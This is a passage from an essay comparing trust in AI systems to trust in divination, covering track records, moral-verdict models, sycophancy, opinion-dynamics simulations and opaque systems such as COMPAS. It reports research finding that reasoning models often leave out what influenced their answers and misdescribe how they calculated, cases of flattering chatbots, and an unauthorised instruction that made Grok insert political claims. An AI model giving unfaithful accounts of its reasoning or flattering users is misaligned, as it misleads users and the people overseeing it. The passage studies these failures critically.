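The program does better than the doctors on both kinds of mole, so the hospital has a good reason to rely on it for similar patients, even if nobody can explain any of its answers. The total alone would be misleading, because the useless rule beats the doctors on that measure. Nuosu clients made a similar mistake when they didn't compare their diviners with guessing. Nobody made a table like this for the Zande oracle, but if they had, the oracle would have scored about the same as the coin.

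People make it with AI as well. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a program could identify sexual orientation from photographs with an accuracy of 81 per cent for men and 71 per cent for women, while human judges scored 61 and 54. Campolo and Crawford object that such figures took the place of any causal explanation. The photographs came from a dating site and showed only white people, so the program may have learned how those users liked to present themselves. A program with this accuracy could also be wrong about most of the men it labels gay. Suppose it is right about 81 per cent of gay men and 81 per cent of straight men, and that 5 per cent of men are gay. Out of 1,000 men, it would label about 41 gay men and 180 straight men as gay, so more than four in five of those labels would be wrong.

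A good record also supports trust only in cases like those it covers. The developers of the shipping software thought it would be most useful in rough or changeable weather, because a crew needs little advice in calm seas. Yet Larsson and Viktorelius report that its predictions could be badly wrong in weather missing from the training data, and severe storms are presumably rare in any training data. So a crew may most want the software's advice in conditions where its record is a poor guide to whether they should trust it.

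Someone can also create an unusual case on purpose. In 2014 researchers added a pattern to a photograph of a panda, too faint for a person to notice, and an image-recognition system labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. The system's thousands of correct answers about ordinary photographs had not revealed this weakness.

Some records have gaps that are hard to fill. A lender never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. The encyclopedia entry *Artificial intelligence* (Cearns 2026) describes a British local authority that used commercial software to identify children at risk of mistreatment, based on data such as their parents' mental health and money problems. If a social worker visits a family and no harm follows, either the visit prevented it or there was never any danger. Greek cities had the same problem with the festivals that Apollo approved. The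 authority could learn more by having social workers visit some low-risk families chosen at random and comparing what they found, if it were willing to spend their time that way.

Relying on answers without explanations has a further drawback, which some writers call intellectual debt. Taking on this debt can be sensible, as it was with aspirin. But an explanation helps people foresee when a method will stop working, and without one they usually find out only when it fails. The debt also grows when unexplained systems affect each other. Ten drugs can interact in 45 pairs, and a hundred drugs in 4,950. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used simple pricing programs, one of which kept its price slightly below the other's, while the other kept its price about 27 per cent above the first's, until a used textbook about flies cost over a million dollars. Each program did what its owner wanted, so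 testing either one alone would have revealed nothing wrong.

Durán and Jongsma also accept that the reliability of a result justifies a doctor in believing it, but not by itself in acting on it. A program may correctly estimate that an operation would give an old man two more years, and he may still prefer to spend the time he has at home.

### Questions with no answer key

In The Spectator's *Deus ex machina* (2023), the anthropologist Webb Keane and the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro describe how traditionalists on the Indonesian island of Sumba use divination when they are troubled and uncertain, especially over moral and political matters, but not for ordinary technical or farming questions. This division makes some sense, because farmers can see for themselves whether a planting method works. But it also means that people consult the oracle on the questions where they are least able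 to judge its answers.

Keane and Shapiro worry that people are now doing this with AI. One of their examples is a model named after Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Users typed in a situation and got a short moral verdict. Liwei Jiang and colleagues built it by training an existing language model on 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations, mostly from American crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Its verdicts could take account of context: killing a bear was wrong, killing a bear to save your child was okay, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child was wrong.

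The first version of their paper gave an accuracy of up to 92.1 per cent, against 52.3 per cent for GPT-3, a larger general-purpose model without such training. But a moral question has no equivalent of the biopsy that can check a diagnosis of a mole. The researchers got the figure by having people judge whether the verdicts were acceptable, so it measures how often the model agreed with people like those it had learned from. A model trained on the views of slave-owners in 1800 might have scored just as well if slave-owners had judged it.

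The public soon found verdicts that almost nobody would accept, such as that you should commit genocide if it made everybody happy. The model apparently gave too much weight to the cheerful phrase, which usually went with harmless acts. Jiang and colleagues revised the model and warned visitors that it was a research prototype whose answers they shouldn't take as advice. They also described its verdicts as predictions of what people would say. That description is fair, and 92 per cent is an impressive result for such predictions. But someone who asks whether to tell his dying father a painful truth probably doesn't want to know what most crowdworkers would say, and if he does, he should know that the verdict is a prediction of their answer.

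If nearly everybody condemns an act, a person about to do it has reason to think again. And a moral verdict often depends on a factual question, such as whether a medicine will hurt, which an AI with a good record on medicines can help answer.

Personal questions are a mixed case. A woman who asks whether to leave her job will see only the result of the choice she makes, but researchers can compare groups of people. The economist Steven Levitt invited people who were undecided about such changes to toss a coin on a website. In results he published in 2021, those whose toss came up for change were more likely to make it, and were happier on average six months later, than those whose toss came up against it. The participants had volunteered and rated their own happiness, so the study is far from perfect. But researchers could test an AI's advice in the same way, by giving it to a random half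 of those who ask and following up with everyone. Until someone does, the woman has no track record by which to judge a chatbot's answer about her job, however confident it sounds.

### Whether stated reasons help

Unlike the fowls and palm nuts used in divination, a chatbot will explain its answer if you ask, and many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This explanation or reasoning makes the AI less opaque only to the extent that it matches what produced the answer.

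Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. It did so 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1, so a reader would usually have seen an argument for the answer without learning that a hint had prompted it.

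Other researchers have looked for mismatches without planting hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions like "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" GPT-4o mini answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, in 13 per cent of pairs, but several stronger models did so in well under 1 per cent. These results are more reassuring than those from planted hints, though a model can be consistent and still leave out what influenced it. Researchers at Google DeepMind also found in 2025 that models have trouble hiding their reasoning on tasks they can't do without writing out the steps. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the percentages are out of date.

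Interpretability researchers try to look inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), another Anthropic team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal calculations estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that it had to end in 5, and together they gave the correct answer, 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one, which is valid arithmetic but wasn't how it had calculated the sum.

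The same team said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that understanding even a short prompt could take hours. Campolo and Crawford raise a more basic difficulty, which is that researchers don't agree on what counts as an explanation. A diagram of internal calculations may satisfy an engineer looking for a fault but be useless to a man whose loan has been refused.

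A chatbot's explanation can still be a good argument even if it misdescribes how the system reached its answer. If a reader checks a chatbot's two reasons for declining a job and finds them convincing, it hardly matters how the system arrived at them, because she has stopped deferring and made up her own mind. Keane and Shapiro make a similar recommendation in The Spectator, where they say bots should present evidence and give probabilities instead of certainties. Their complaint that bots never name their sources is out of date, because many chatbots now link to web pages, though the links only help readers who open them.

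Stated reasons offer much less protection against bias, because a biased adviser can give true reasons for one side and leave out the rest. Someone who knows enough to notice the omissions has some protection, but people with that much knowledge also have the least need for advice.

### Flattery and ownership

A chatbot's answer is less independent of the person asking than a drawn lot is, because it depends on what she typed, and sycophancy tends to push it towards what she hopes to hear.

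Suppose a man thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that he should sell his house. If he asks an AI neutrally, it will recommend selling 70 per cent of the time when selling is right and 30 per cent when selling is wrong, so a recommendation to sell should raise his estimate to 78 per cent. If he first tells the AI that he very much wants to sell, it will recommend selling 90 per cent of the time when selling is right and 80 per cent when selling is wrong, so the same recommendation should raise his estimate only to 63 per cent. He will probably find the second recommendation more convincing, because it repeats his own reasons.

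He can reduce the problem by hiding his preference, as clients in Uganda did with their diviners, or by asking for the best case against selling. He has less control over how the company trained the system. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because its replies had become excessively flattering, and later explained that it had relied too much on users' short-term reactions. Diviners also had clients to please, but they couldn't adjust the palm nuts to please them.

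The owner may also have aims other than pleasing customers. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began adding comments about "white genocide" in South Africa to its replies on unrelated subjects, such as baseball. Musk had made similar claims. xAI said somebody had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation. People noticed because the comments were so out of place. The Spartans should have noticed the Pythia's repeated command for the same reason. If the new instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, far fewer people would have suspected anything.

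Smaller operators can do the same. Keane and Shapiro report that some apps imitating the Hindu god Krishna have approved of killing unbelievers and supported India's ruling party. They don't establish whether anybody intended this, and users had no way to find out.

An AI system can still be useful when the company that makes it has an interest in what users believe about it. Drug companies have the same interest, and doctors rely on their products because regulators require trials. A company's own figures for its AI deserve about as much trust as a drug company's trial results would if nobody else could run the trial.

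### Many people asking the same few systems

People can gain by asking several independent advisers, as the Gisu do with their three diviners. If each of three advisers is right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. If all three instead repeat the same AI's answer, and the AI is also right 80 per cent of the time, their agreement adds nothing. A whole society could lose the benefit of independent opinions this way.

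Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, simulated a community of 500 people, each with an opinion somewhere between 0 and 1 about a quantity whose true value was 0.8. Their opinions began scattered evenly over the whole range. In the standard version of the model, each person repeatedly moves to the average of the opinions near their own and ignores those further away. Rodrigo added an oracle that knew nothing about the truth except through people, and whose answer was simply the average of their opinions. A person's next opinion was then

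β × (oracle's answer) + (1 − β) × [α × (truth) + (1 − α) × (average of nearby opinions)],

where β is the weight the person gives the oracle and α the weight they give their own evidence of the truth, such as an experiment.

When nobody had any evidence and everybody listened to the oracle, all 500 eventually agreed on about 0.5, which was wrong. When everybody had evidence, they all reached the correct answer, 0.8. Rodrigo had expected the oracle to get them there sooner, but it could slow them down, especially when people gave it a lot of weight and gave little to their evidence. They first converged on the oracle's answer and then moved slowly towards the truth together. Suppose the oracle averages current opinions, its weight (β) is 0.32 and the weight on evidence (α) is 0.01. A community that has already agreed then closes 0.68 per cent of the remaining gap at each step, compared with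 1 per cent without the oracle, so halving the error takes about 102 steps instead of 69.

The oracle could also help. When only some people had evidence and relied on it heavily, they moved to the truth so fast that they left everyone else behind in separate camps. An oracle that everybody consulted kept the community together. In one run, all 500 people reached the truth even though only 5 per cent had any evidence. But people had to accept the oracle's answer even when it was far from their own opinion. If they listened only when it was close, the camps often survived. A sycophantic AI therefore can't bring people together, because it gives each user an answer near his own opinion.

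Rodrigo's oracle had no owner, but his equation also shows how far an owner with a stake in the answers could shift opinion. Suppose the owner makes every answer 0.01 lower than the true average, with the same weights as before. The community then settles at about 0.33 instead of 0.8, because people move slightly towards the altered answer, the oracle averages their new opinions, and the owner lowers the result again. The slide stops only because people give a small weight to their own evidence. If that weight were 0.32 instead of 0.01, they would settle at about 0.785.

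Rodrigo's description of an AI oracle is too simple, as he suspects, because an LLM doesn't average everyone's current opinion and people don't consult one about the same number hundreds of times. The exact values mean little, since he ran each setting five times to see general patterns, and nobody has yet compared those patterns with real communities. The feedback is still a reasonable worry, because people publish text they wrote with AI and companies train later models on published text. It is also a reason for some people to keep measuring things themselves, even when asking the AI would be quicker and usually just as good.

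### Reasons owed by the state

Bad advice from a chatbot mostly harms the person who takes it, but when that person is an official, it harms people who didn't choose to consult the chatbot.

Boyer has this in mind when he calls "following the science" a dangerous illusion. He objects when leaders present science, a human process of debate, judgement and dissent, as a revelation that leaves them no choice. He doesn't object to governments using it. Suppose a model estimates that closing schools for a month would prevent 200 deaths. If the model has a good record, a minister may be right to accept the number without understanding the mathematics. But the estimate doesn't determine how she should weigh those deaths against a month of lost schooling. If she announces that she is following the science, she hides the fact that she made that judgement herself. She could hide it just as easily by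 saying that she is following an AI's recommendation.

Many philosophers and lawyers think the state also owes people reasons for decisions that harm them. Without reasons, people can't tell whether an official used the wrong file or broke the law, so they don't know what to appeal against. Campolo and Crawford warn that opaque systems threaten both due process and people's wider ability to contest how others classify them. Lazaro adds that someone may have to live with a profile without ever getting the chance to describe their own life.

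In the best-known case, a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The company treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis couldn't examine how the program had weighed the facts about him. In 2016 the state's supreme court ruled that judges could keep using such scores if the reports included written warnings about their limits and judges didn't let a score decide the sentence. This protection is rather weak, because a judge who has seen "high risk" can't easily tell how much it has influenced her.

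The obvious reply is that human officials are opaque too. A judge may treat a defendant more harshly because of his accent and believe that she doesn't. Campolo and Crawford concede that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can't put it into words. Software may even be fairer. Lazaro cites findings that AI systems discriminated about 40 per cent less than human loan officers. An applicant who would have suffered from an officer's prejudice might reasonably prefer the machine, even if it gives no reasons.

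This reply is strong against anyone who demands that officials reveal everything that influenced them, but courts don't demand that. They require a judge to give grounds that the law recognises and the facts support, and a higher court can test those grounds without knowing what she was thinking. An AI could help to draft such grounds if an official checks them, adopts them and has to answer for them. A risk score alone gives the defendant much less to dispute than stated grounds do.

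Software is easier to test than a judge. If its owner allows it, testers can give a program the same case a thousand times in an afternoon, changing only the defendant's name or address, to see whether the sentence changes. Commercial secrecy that prevents such tests is much harder to excuse than technical opacity, because nobody chose to make neural networks hard to understand, but a government buying one can refuse to sign a contract that keeps testers out.
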